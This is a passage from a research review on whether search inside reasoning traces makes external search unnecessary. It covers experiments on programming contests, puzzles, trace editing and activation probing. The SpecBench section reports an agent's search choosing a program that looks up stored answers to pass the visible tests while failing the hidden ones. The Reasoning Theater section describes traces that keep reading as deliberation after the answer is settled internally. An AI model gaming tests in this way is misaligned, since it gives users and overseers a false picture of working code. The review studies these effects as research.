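### Switching the trace off

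Researchers could help separate several of these explanations by measuring one model's search gain with its reasoning trace on and off. They could then repeat both measurements with a perfect evaluator, such as a proof checker or the hidden tests for a programming task.

| Main cause of the small gain | Search gain with the usual evaluator | Search gain with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Trace search | Large with the trace off, small with it on | Still larger with the trace off |
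| Latent planning | Small in both cases | Small in both cases |
| Better first steps | Small in both cases | Small in both cases, if most first steps are already right |
| Weak evaluators | Small or negative in both cases | Large in both cases |

Latent planning and better first steps lead to nearly the same predictions, because planning inside a forward pass is one way to find a good first step. A model could also recognise a good step from similar problems in its training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence from inside the network or tests on unfamiliar problems that require looking further ahead than one forward pass allows.

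Here is the test worked through with invented numbers:

| | Trace off | Trace on |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 40% | 60% |
| Search with the usual evaluator | 52% | 63% |
| Search with a perfect evaluator | 60% | 66% |

With the usual evaluator, search adds 12 points with the trace off and 3 points with it on. The higher starting score with the trace on can't explain the difference. Search multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 with the trace off, and the same factor would raise the trace-on score from 60% to 71%, a gain of 11 points. A perfect evaluator increases the gains to 20 and 6 points, so the usual evaluator misses some good candidates, but the gain is still much larger with the trace off. These results would support search in the trace as the explanation.

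If the usual evaluator had instead raised the scores only to 41% and 61%, while the perfect one raised them to 60% and 77%, the weak evaluator would be the main problem. If the scores in the trace-off column had started at 58% and risen only to 60% and 62%, the model would hardly need the trace or the search, which would point to latent planning or better first steps.

The test has practical difficulties. Traces use a lot of tokens, so researchers should also compare the model with its trace on and off at equal computation. A model with its trace off may reason in its visible answer instead. A scaffold with a perfect evaluator can gain from lucky guesses, so some gain with the trace on would not disprove trace search. Comparing the gains with the trace on and off is more informative than the size of either gain.

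This design also can't isolate the effects of test runs or plain-loop training. Researchers would need to vary access to code execution to isolate the first, and train otherwise identical models with and without a tree to isolate the second.

### Experiments that come close

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B's play in a game at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the model wrote more, its traces contained larger search trees, and it won more often. The paper treats this as causal evidence that search improves play. That is reasonable, but the extra text may also have helped in other ways, such as more careful evaluation of each move. The experiment had no external search, so it can't show whether search in the trace makes external search redundant.

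Ma, He and colleagues (2025) came closer to the full test in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They switched off the trace by filling the model's reasoning section with a short statement that the thinking was finished. They then sampled up to 64 answers per problem and counted how often at least one was correct, which is the score a perfect evaluator would get by choosing among them.

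On the mathematics and coding problems, single answers were less accurate with the trace off, but the difference disappeared at the largest number of samples. Repeated sampling therefore added more with the trace off, as the trace-search explanation predicts. But on two collections of formal theorem-proving problems, the results were about the same with the trace on and off for any number of samples, even though the model used 3.3 to 3.7 times as many tokens with the trace on, so the written search seems to have contributed little there.

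A ceiling effect may explain part of the catching-up, since an ordinary Qwen model also caught up on two of the mathematics collections. Turning off the trace didn't remove all written reasoning, because the model still wrote out a solution, and on the coding problems it hardly reduced the number of tokens. Ma and colleagues tested independent sampling, and a tree search might behave differently.

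The results with ordinary selection methods show how much the evaluator matters. With the trace off and a limit of 3,500 tokens, the samples included a correct answer for 77.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. Majority voting selected a correct answer for 46.7% of the problems, and selecting the answer with the highest model confidence did so for only 20.0%.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, applied one search method to both ordinary and reasoning-trained models. Their method, also called S\*, generates 16 programs and has a model debug each one for up to two rounds, using the public tests. To choose among the results, a model writes inputs that should make two candidate programs behave differently, runs both and judges the outputs. This evaluator isn't perfect, but it has real evidence to work with. On 511 programming problems, the scores changed as follows:

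| Size | Qwen2.5-Coder (ordinary) | Odds multiplied by | Qwen trained on R1's traces | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 29.4% to 54.4% | 2.9 | 48.4% to 73.2% | 2.9 |
| 14B | 44.8% to 64.6% | 2.2 | 63.2% to 82.8% | 2.8 |
| 32B | 47.4% to 70.1% | 2.6 | 69.1% to 85.7% | 2.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gained fewer points than the ordinary one (16.6 versus 22.7), but the method improved its odds of success just as much. At the smaller sizes, even the gains in points were nearly identical. This is good evidence that learning to search within a reasoning trace doesn't by itself make external search redundant. It is also consistent with the idea that weak evaluators limited other searches.

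The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ordinary models had specialised training in programming and S\* supplies test results as well as search. OpenAI's models showed more of a decline, with S\* multiplying the odds by 2.3 for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for the reasoning-trained o1-mini.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which a model repeatedly revises one program after seeing its test results. This added 12.1 points for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model but only 1.0 for the reasoning model of the same size. However, the ordinary model revised its own programs, while GPT-4o mini revised the reasoning model's. The second gain may therefore be smaller only because GPT-4o mini was poor at correcting a stronger model's code, not because trace search made outside revision redundant.

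## The view that external search still pays

The opposing view is that external search still helps reasoning-trained models, but on harder problems and when it chooses among larger units. Tree of Thoughts and SWE-Search chose among single steps, whereas recent systems mostly choose among whole attempts, each with its own long reasoning trace. The best evidence comes from programming contests, where researchers have published results for one reasoning-trained model on the same problems with and without search, a comparison that OpenAI left out for o3.

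### Thousands of attempts per subtask

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied GenCluster to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight, reasoning-trained model, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. The scaffold then ran them on generated inputs and grouped the programs that produced identical outputs, as o1-ioi's pipeline did.

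GenCluster then ranks the groups in a tournament. It enters each group's program with the longest reasoning trace in ten matches against randomly chosen groups. In each match, the model picks the better of the two programs. The scaffold submits programs from the groups with the most wins, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing submissions from the same programs:

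| How the scaffold chose | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning traces | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-trace program (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

A gold medal required 438.3 points. GenCluster beat random choice by 147 points, while o1-ioi's pipeline had beaten it by 57 on the previous year's problems. The problems and models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that search has become more useful, but 147 points is a large gain for a reasoning-trained model.

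Nearly all of the gain came from the tournament. Choosing the largest groups was no better than choosing at random, probably because correct programs are rare on hard problems. The evaluator was gpt-oss-120b itself, so the model could often recognise a good program that it seldom wrote. Checking within each trace had not made full use of that ability.

The 50 submissions per problem from o3 were the ones that had used the most computation. A similar selection rule did worse than chance with gpt-oss-120b, as the top row of the table shows, so we cannot assume that selecting this way helped o3.

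GenCluster's top score comes from a single run and is only 8 points above the gold threshold. The method also requires a very large amount of compute, about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and as many again for the tournament.

### Feedback between rounds

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) replaced the single large batch with GenCorrect, a method that works in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the scaffold submits ten that differ from one another. The next round's prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works and to target what doesn't.

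They tested it on two models that they had trained on reasoning traces for programming problems. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC has 550 billion. The scores on the 2025 IOI were:

| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, after one round | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, after five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Best of 200 attempts, with no submission limit | 461 | 505 |

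Reinforcement learning had raised Nano-CC's score for one attempt by 11 points, from 280 to 291. GenCorrect added 177.

In the same experiments, extra attempts did not become less useful when the smaller model's reasoning traces improved. Before the special training, the model scored 130 with one attempt and 272 with the best of 200. Afterwards, it scored 291 and 461, so the gain rose from 142 points to 170. If we treat the share of points as a success rate, extra attempts multiplied the odds of success by 3.0 before the training and by 3.5 after it. The original model already had some reasoning training, so this compares a weaker reasoner with a stronger one. Taking the best of 200 also assumes a perfect evaluator.

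During the 2026 IOI, a version of Ultra-CC adapted for the contest scored 535.4 under the human contestants' time and submission limits, using up to 760 GPUs at once. The best human scored 498.27, and the gold medal cutoff was 361.12. In five later runs, the ordinary version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72. The published comparison for 2026 doesn't include a score for a single attempt, so only the 2025 results show how much the search added.

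Some of GenCorrect's gain comes from the grader's feedback rather than from search. After each round, the contest's own grader reports how many points each program earned, which a model can't reliably work out in its trace. Later rounds helped less on the 12 problems of the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the grader reports only whether a program passed. Nano-CC went from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4, and Ultra-CC from 9.0 to 9.6. A useful baseline would be a simple loop in which the model submits one program, reads its score and revises it, up to 50 times.

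### One long trace or many short attempts

The contest systems use far more computation than a single trace. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal computation, using very small models trained from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. One model learned from depth-first searches written out as text, including all the dead ends. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts at each puzzle, which counted as solved if any attempt was right.

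Equal computation doesn't mean equal numbers of tokens, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Per layer of the network, the cost of writing T tokens is roughly

> c · T + d · T(T + 1)/2

where d is the width of the network and c is the fixed work per token. For the 17-million-parameter Countdown model, d is 512 and c is about 2.2 million. One trace of 4,096 tokens therefore costs about 1.4 times as much as sixteen separate texts of 256 tokens. The penalty grows with length.

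Independent attempts beat backtracking on Countdown at every budget tested, but backtracking won on Sudoku. Gandhi and Lee's earlier Countdown experiment had favoured the search-trained model by about two to one, but the other model could not use the same amount of computation for extra tries.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while their Sudoku puzzles had 50 to 60 empty cells. As a simplified example, if a model gets each step right 90% of the time, an independent attempt succeeds 73% of the time on a three-step puzzle but only 0.5% of the time on a 50-step one. Starting again throws away all the correct steps, while backtracking can keep most of them.

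They tested this explanation by changing the search depth. Joining two Countdown puzzles end to end shrank the advantage of independent attempts and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells shrank backtracking's advantage for the 38-million-parameter model, but the results for a smaller model were unclear.

Some of the backtracking model's disadvantage on Countdown came from the searches it had learned to imitate. The program that wrote them solved only 57% of its puzzles. Making the model larger didn't help, but reinforcement learning raised its score to nearly 70% at the largest budget, about what the other model scored before any reinforcement learning.

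Reinforcement learning had a different effect on the model without backtracking. Its first attempt was now right about 42% of the time, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less. This suggests another reason external search might add less to recent models. Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers, leaving an evaluator less to choose from, even if the model never learns to search in its trace.

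The models were tiny, and the puzzles had answers that were easy to check. On Countdown, a majority vote, which needs no checker, did about as well as a single attempt. Independent attempts are therefore a good use of computation only if something can identify the correct one.

### Dead ends in the context

Failed branches in a trace could help a model avoid repeating a mistake, but they could also make it stick to a bad idea. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Gemini 2.5. Each model either answered a problem several times independently or answered again after seeing one or more of its previous solutions. For the same number of solutions, independent answers did better on both competition mathematics and programming.

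Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy didn't fall when the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the programming problems, so long context wasn't the main cause. Independent answers also kept their advantage over successive ones when the researchers applied the same selection method to both, so the advantage wasn't only due to selection.

The models seemed to explore less when given an earlier answer. When shown all its previous solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average, and its new programs closely resembled the old ones. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth tries, even though it had been given the error message.

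This test differs somewhat from backtracking within one trace, because the models saw their old solutions without the full reasoning behind them. It also compared equal numbers of solutions, and the successive ones used fewer tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) held the number of tokens equal and found the opposite result. On a set of hard science questions, repeatedly refining one answer beat voting among independent answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points. The budgets were only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, so splitting them left few tokens for each answer. Independent attempts may help only when each one can be long enough to solve the problem.

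External search can also use far more tokens than one trace can hold. gpt-oss-120b can write only about 120,000 tokens at a time, so GenCluster's 7.3 billion tokens of attempts would fill about 60,000 traces of maximum length. Writing them in sequence at 100 tokens a second would take more than two years. An external program can run the attempts in parallel and start each one from a clean state, which for a coding agent includes the original files.

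The disadvantage is that independent attempts can't use each other's results, and many may contain the same mistake. GenCorrect compromises by passing a few programs from one round to the next while still producing many new ones in parallel.

### Looking ahead at every step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, defend external search at the level of single steps. They argue that step-by-step reasoning is a greedy policy, meaning that it always takes the action that looks best now:

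> π(s) = the action a that maximises û(s, a)

Here s is the current state and û is a score that need not reflect long-term consequences. Suppose û is higher for action a than for action b in some state. Wang and colleagues construct a two-step task in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M at the next step. The greedy policy chooses a and gets 0. Since M can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how much reward the policy can miss.

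Keeping several options doesn't remove the problem. If a search keeps the B options with the highest scores, the task can include B + 1 dead ends that score higher than the good option, so the search drops it. A policy that simulates one step further finds the reward and chooses correctly.

The proofs are sound, but they apply to reasoning models only if those models choose actions by a short-sighted score. If û already reflected the long-term value of each action, the greedy policy would be optimal. A model can also work out in its trace where an action leads before choosing it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, models whose traces contained larger search trees tended to win more games, including within the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of construction to show that a policy that looks k steps ahead can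 also miss every reward if each one lies one step beyond that.

Their method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps and has a language model compare the paths. It takes only the first action of the best path, then plans again. Most tests used questions about a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts. The agent follows links in the graph from one entity to another. The researchers made sure that every graph contained a path to the answer.

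Averaged over four models and two agent frameworks, accuracy on the hardest of three question sets was 59.8% with greedy choice and 71.8% with FLARE. On the other two, it rose from 78.2% to 89.9% and from 76.5% to 87.8%. FLARE also chose traps less often, which the researchers defined as first moves that score well but lead to a much worse position. Across the question sets, the greedy agent chose a trap 55.6% of the time and FLARE 17.8%.

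The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. None of them has reasoning training, so the results provide little evidence about whether search in the reasoning trace makes lookahead redundant. They do suggest that a better model doesn't automatically need less lookahead. On the hardest question set in one framework, FLARE added 11.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.4 for GPT-4o.

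The closest comparison with a reasoning-trained model comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and action | 61.3% |
| ReAct with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | 73.5% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The bottom two rows differ by less than one task out of 200. A trained model can apparently match explicit lookahead without running a search, which favours the replacement view. But the comparison doesn't show whether adding FLARE to the trained model would have improved it further.

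Searching over single steps also uses a small budget inefficiently. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two such methods on mathematics problems with small Llama models. A version of Monte Carlo tree search run with Llama 3.1 8B produced a complete answer to only 26.0% of the harder problems with 3,000 tokens per problem, and to 68.8% with 10,000. The other method merged similar branches and so finished sooner, but it often ran out of branches to explore, and it used around 2,000 tokens whether its limit was 3,000 or 10,000. Sampling whole attempts avoids both problems, which may be one reason recent systems tend to use it instead.

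### Search around coding agents

Coding agents can serve as the inner part of a larger search, in which every node is a whole version of a program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested this with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They compared three outer loops:

- Linear keeps revising the latest version.
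- Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best test score so far.
- AIDE runs a tree search that usually expands the best version but can also start new branches.

Linear is close to a plain loop, so comparing it with AIDE shows roughly what a tree adds. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. On the hidden tests, Codex did best with AIDE and OpenCode did worst with it. Claude Code's visible scores hardly differed between the three loops, and its hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower in each.

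The tree search also sometimes selected a worse program. On one task, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. AIDE selected a version that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Another version was an actual compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

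Zhao and colleagues found that more search steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. Their results therefore give little support for a general benefit from outer tree search, even though the tasks left current agents plenty of room to improve. In a programming contest, the official grader limits the damage from choosing a wrong program, which only wastes a submission.

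### Whether choosing among attempts counts

Someone who thinks trace search has replaced external search can accept the contest results and reply that GenCluster only chooses among finished traces, whereas Tree of Thoughts guides the reasoning step by step. Trace search may have made that guidance redundant while leaving the final choice to an external method. Brown's complaint about unequal computation also applies, since GenCluster used billions of tokens to reach its score.

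The reply is reasonable as a narrower claim. ALFWorld gives it some support, and GenCluster and GenCorrect don't contradict it. But accepting it means dropping the broader claim that external search adds nothing, because generating and selecting whole solutions is also external search.

The two jobs also overlap, because a whole reasoning trace can be one step in a larger search. GenCorrect uses the results of finished programs to decide what the model should try next, much as a tree search uses the results of earlier steps. AIDE builds an actual tree whose nodes are complete versions of a program.

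The objection about computation is strongest when the budget fits in one trace. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the better choice then depends on the problem's depth and on whether something can check the answers. Once the budget exceeds the longest possible trace, something has to decide how to divide the work and what to carry forward. A model could learn to make those decisions, as the model in TreeFlex learned to choose which saved state to resume, but the search would still extend beyond a single trace.

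## Whether backtracking and checking in traces change the answer

Trace search can replace external search only if it affects the answer. A model might write "wait, let me check" because its training examples contained such phrases, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Something else, such as better first steps, would then have to explain why the model gains little from external search. Researchers have tested this by interrupting traces, editing them, and reading the network's internal state while it writes. Much of the text makes little difference to the answer on easy questions, but it matters more on hard ones, though models search rather badly.

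### Testing whether a step matters

In the invented Game of 24 trace, the model rejects 4 + 9, goes back and tries 13 − 9. A researcher who wants to know whether going back affected the answer has several options:

- **Forcing an early answer.** The researcher cuts the trace off at some point and makes the model answer at once. If it already gives the right expression, it didn't need the rest of the trace. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the interruption itself may throw the model off.
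- **Probing activations.** Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from them, in this case the answer the model will eventually give. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.
- **Deleting or corrupting a step.** The researcher edits the trace and lets the model continue from the edited version.
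- **Resampling.** The model writes many continuations from just before a step and many from just after it. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second end in the right answer, the step doubled the chance of success.

Resampling measures a step's effect most directly, but it takes a lot of compute for large models and long traces. Experiments that edit a trace usually need resampling too, because a single continuation could succeed or fail by chance.

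### Answers that the model settles early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's answer before it finishes its trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

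The first method was a probe that pools the activations of all the tokens so far, because a simpler probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the pooled probe predicted the model's eventual answer 88% of the time, averaged across positions in the trace. The second method was forced answering. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and identified which option the text was leaning towards, or output "N/A" if there was none.

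On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could identify the answer from the text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the text still reads as deliberation after the model has internally settled on its answer. They measured it with a performativity rate, which compares how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A rate of 0 means that the answer could be read from the text at the same pace as from the model's internal state.

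| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, R1's internal state and its text approached the answer together, as one would expect if the written reasoning was producing the answer. GPT-OSS falls between this pattern and performative reasoning on the same questions, so difficulty doesn't remove performative reasoning in every model.

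The rate also depends on the instructions given to the reader, Gemini. It had to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option, so a trace that goes through the four options neutrally counts as concealing the answer. Some of the measured gap may come from this rule.

One example is a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave over 90% to one option before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading hardly changed. Another example is a question about the output of a line of Python 3. The probe first pointed to the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

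The gap was smaller for smaller models. The researchers ran the same comparison on MMLU-Redux with four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. The probe could predict R1's answer much earlier than theirs, presumably because R1 has memorized more of the facts. A large model may therefore recall an answer that a small model has to work out.

If the model has already settled, it could stop writing. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, with similar accuracy.)

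These results are weaker evidence against the trace-search explanation than they first appear. External search also helped little on recall questions. In 2023, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score on general-knowledge questions by one point. If a task doesn't need search, it isn't surprising that text resembling search has no effect.

Models don't always settle on an answer early in their reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that has to decide whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision barely better than a baseline that saw only the text, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's score jumped to 0.976. That final score may only reflect what the model has already written, but the low earlier scores are evidence against an early decision.

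### Whether "wait" marks a change of mind

Backtracking might not affect the answer even in a trace that is otherwise useful. Boppana and colleagues therefore had Gemini mark every backtrack, sudden realisation and reconsideration in the traces. They compared traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout with all the others.

On MMLU-Redux, apparent changes of mind were about half as common in traces where, by the probe's measure, the model was confident throughout. R1 had 215 such traces out of 522, with 0.020 apparent changes of mind per step, against 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but R1's rates imply that roughly one in seven came from a confident trace.

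Traces with backtracking tend to be those in which the model's internal answer was uncertain or changed, but it is much less clear that the backtracking and the internal change happen at about the same time. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence from one step to the next, and checked whether a written change of mind came within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, written changes of mind were about twice as common after a jump as otherwise, which suggests that the text reflects a change that has already happened. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and with GPT-OSS the written change sometimes seemed to come first. The results also varied a lot with the window size and the jump threshold.

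Backtracking is therefore decent evidence that a question was hard for the model, but poor evidence that the model's answer changed at the backtracking sentence or because of it.

A model can also change course without writing "wait". *ARBOR* (2026) tracked the state of the search in traces by Qwen3-8B. In the Game of 24, the model often returned to branches it had ruled out earlier, by a median of 79 steps, and it wrote that it was doing so only 3.5% of the time. Counting phrases such as "let me go back" would miss most of these returns.

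### Second thoughts after a first answer

*First Try Matters* found that the reflections after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirm that answer and rarely correct it. In traces from eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

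The 2% figure makes checking look more useless than it is. Most first answers were right, and a check of a right answer should leave it alone. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the rest of the trace fixed, minus the right ones it spoiled. Averaged over the eight models, the published scores give:

| Problem set | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong first answers fixed (net) |
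|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |

Checking fixed a large share of the errors on MATH-500, the easiest set, and almost none on AIME 2024. Perhaps errors on easy problems are often slips that checking can catch, while errors on hard ones come from a wrong idea that persists when the model checks its work. Answer format may also matter, because AIME answers are whole numbers, while some answers in the other sets are expressions, for which a first candidate may be incomplete rather than wrong.

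This seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, where the trace contributed more to the answer on harder questions. But *First Try Matters* counts only what comes after the first complete candidate answer, and the model may have searched a lot before that. On AIME 2025, R1 wrote about 11,800 tokens before its first candidate and 3,600 after it. On MATH-500, it wrote about 2,200 of each. So on hard problems, most of the tokens in which the model could search come before the first candidate, and this method leaves them out.

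The training experiments have the same gap. Reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that the training mainly improves the first attempt. These results don't show whether it does so by teaching the model to choose better steps or to search before it commits to an answer.

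They also trained ordinary models on sets of traces in which the proportion of successful corrections ranged from none to all. Raising the proportion did not make the models better at fixing wrong answers. This fits the earlier finding that models learn little about correcting their own mistakes by imitating someone else's corrections.

### What abandoned branches do to accuracy

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn the part of each trace before the answer into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. For each of ten models, they compared 16 traces of the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't distort the result. For every model, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to end in the right answer. In mathematics, this pattern was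 clearest on the harder problems.

That could simply mean that an attempt going badly contains more dead ends. To test this, the researchers took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS 120B, cut each one off just after a failed branch, and had the model continue it eight times. They then repeated this with the failed branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

| Trace cut after | Branch left in | Branch summarised | Branch deleted |
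|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

(The figures are the share of continuations that reached the right answer.)

This is good evidence that the text of a trace affects the answer. The models had already given up on these branches, yet the branches still lowered their chances of answering correctly by 8 to 14 points. A failed attempt seems to keep influencing the model even after it backtracks, much as Gemini 2.5 kept rewriting the same program when it could see its earlier ones.

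The size of the effect is less certain, because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer. Cutting text from a failed trace removes part of what went wrong, whether or not the failed branch caused the error. The same edit might have harmed successful traces, since a failed branch can also steer the model away from approaches that don't work. With R1, replacing the branch with a short summary worked nearly as well as deleting it, so the harm seems to come mostly from the long text rather than from the information that the attempt failed.

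A scaffold can therefore still help. External search normally starts each branch from a clean context, and selecting among traces can help too. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. Reasoning-trained models thus gained from search even with an evaluator that doesn't check the answer, but the contest has only 30 problems.

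### How thoroughly models explore

A search can change the answer even when it is done poorly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that reasoning-trained models wander rather than explore systematically. They call an exploration systematic if every move is legal, it reaches a solution, and every state it visits helps either to find a solution or to rule something out.

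Their formula shows why this may go unnoticed on easy tasks. Suppose a solution lies d decisions deep in a tree, and at each decision the model has a probability q of keeping the branch that leads to it. If there are m solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

> p = 1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m

With q at 95% and ten solutions, the model succeeds almost every time at a depth of 5, 99% of the time at a depth of 20, and 57% of the time at a depth of 50. With only one solution, the figures are 81%, 38% and 8%. The formula treats misses as independent, which isn't true for solutions that share a branch, so the real plateau would be less flat. Even so, a model that overlooks one branch in twenty can solve nearly all shallow problems and still fail often on deep ones.

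While playing the Game of 24 with 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, getting 19 each time, because it kept no record of what it had already tried. QwQ-32B cycled through the same two ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens. In other traces, the model backtracked to the wrong state, a mistake that an external program with a stored tree can't make.

Lu and colleagues also asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items that included duplicates. All six, including o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. The test is demanding because the models had to find every solution rather than one and write their steps in a fixed format. The models are from early 2025 or before, so the exact limits are out of date, and a current coding agent would write a short loop to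 produce the list.

### The sceptical case

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that models do better when they write something before answering, but deny that this is a reason to read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The words may sound like human problem-solving because the training data contains so much of it.

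Their main evidence comes from mazes. Like Lehnert and colleagues, they trained models on written-out A* searches followed by the route. A program can check such a log line by line, but it can't check R1's free-form prose that way. Whether the log was valid was only loosely related to whether the route was right, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

The researchers then trained models on swapped logs, pairing each maze with the search log of a different maze. These models performed as well as those trained on the correct logs, and sometimes better. Performance dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs, which suggests that consistency in the logs mattered more than their meaning. Subsequent reinforcement learning improved the routes further, but the logs stayed almost entirely invalid.

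They found something similar in language models fine-tuned to answer questions in steps. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps with correct final answers outperformed models trained on correct steps. They also cite work by Li and colleagues in which a model trained on traces full of wrong arithmetic still improved greatly at mathematics and coding.

Trace length was also a poor sign of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced an extremely long trace for an empty grid, where the route is trivial and A-star would need hardly any steps. In many cases it continued until it ran out of context.

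These experiments weaken one argument for trace search, which rests on Lehnert and colleagues' finding that their models did better on large mazes when they wrote out a search first. If a log from the wrong maze can help as well, some of that benefit may come from the extra text and not from its content. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens work like an addition to the prompt that happens to make a correct answer more likely. The trace would then improve answers for a reason other than search.

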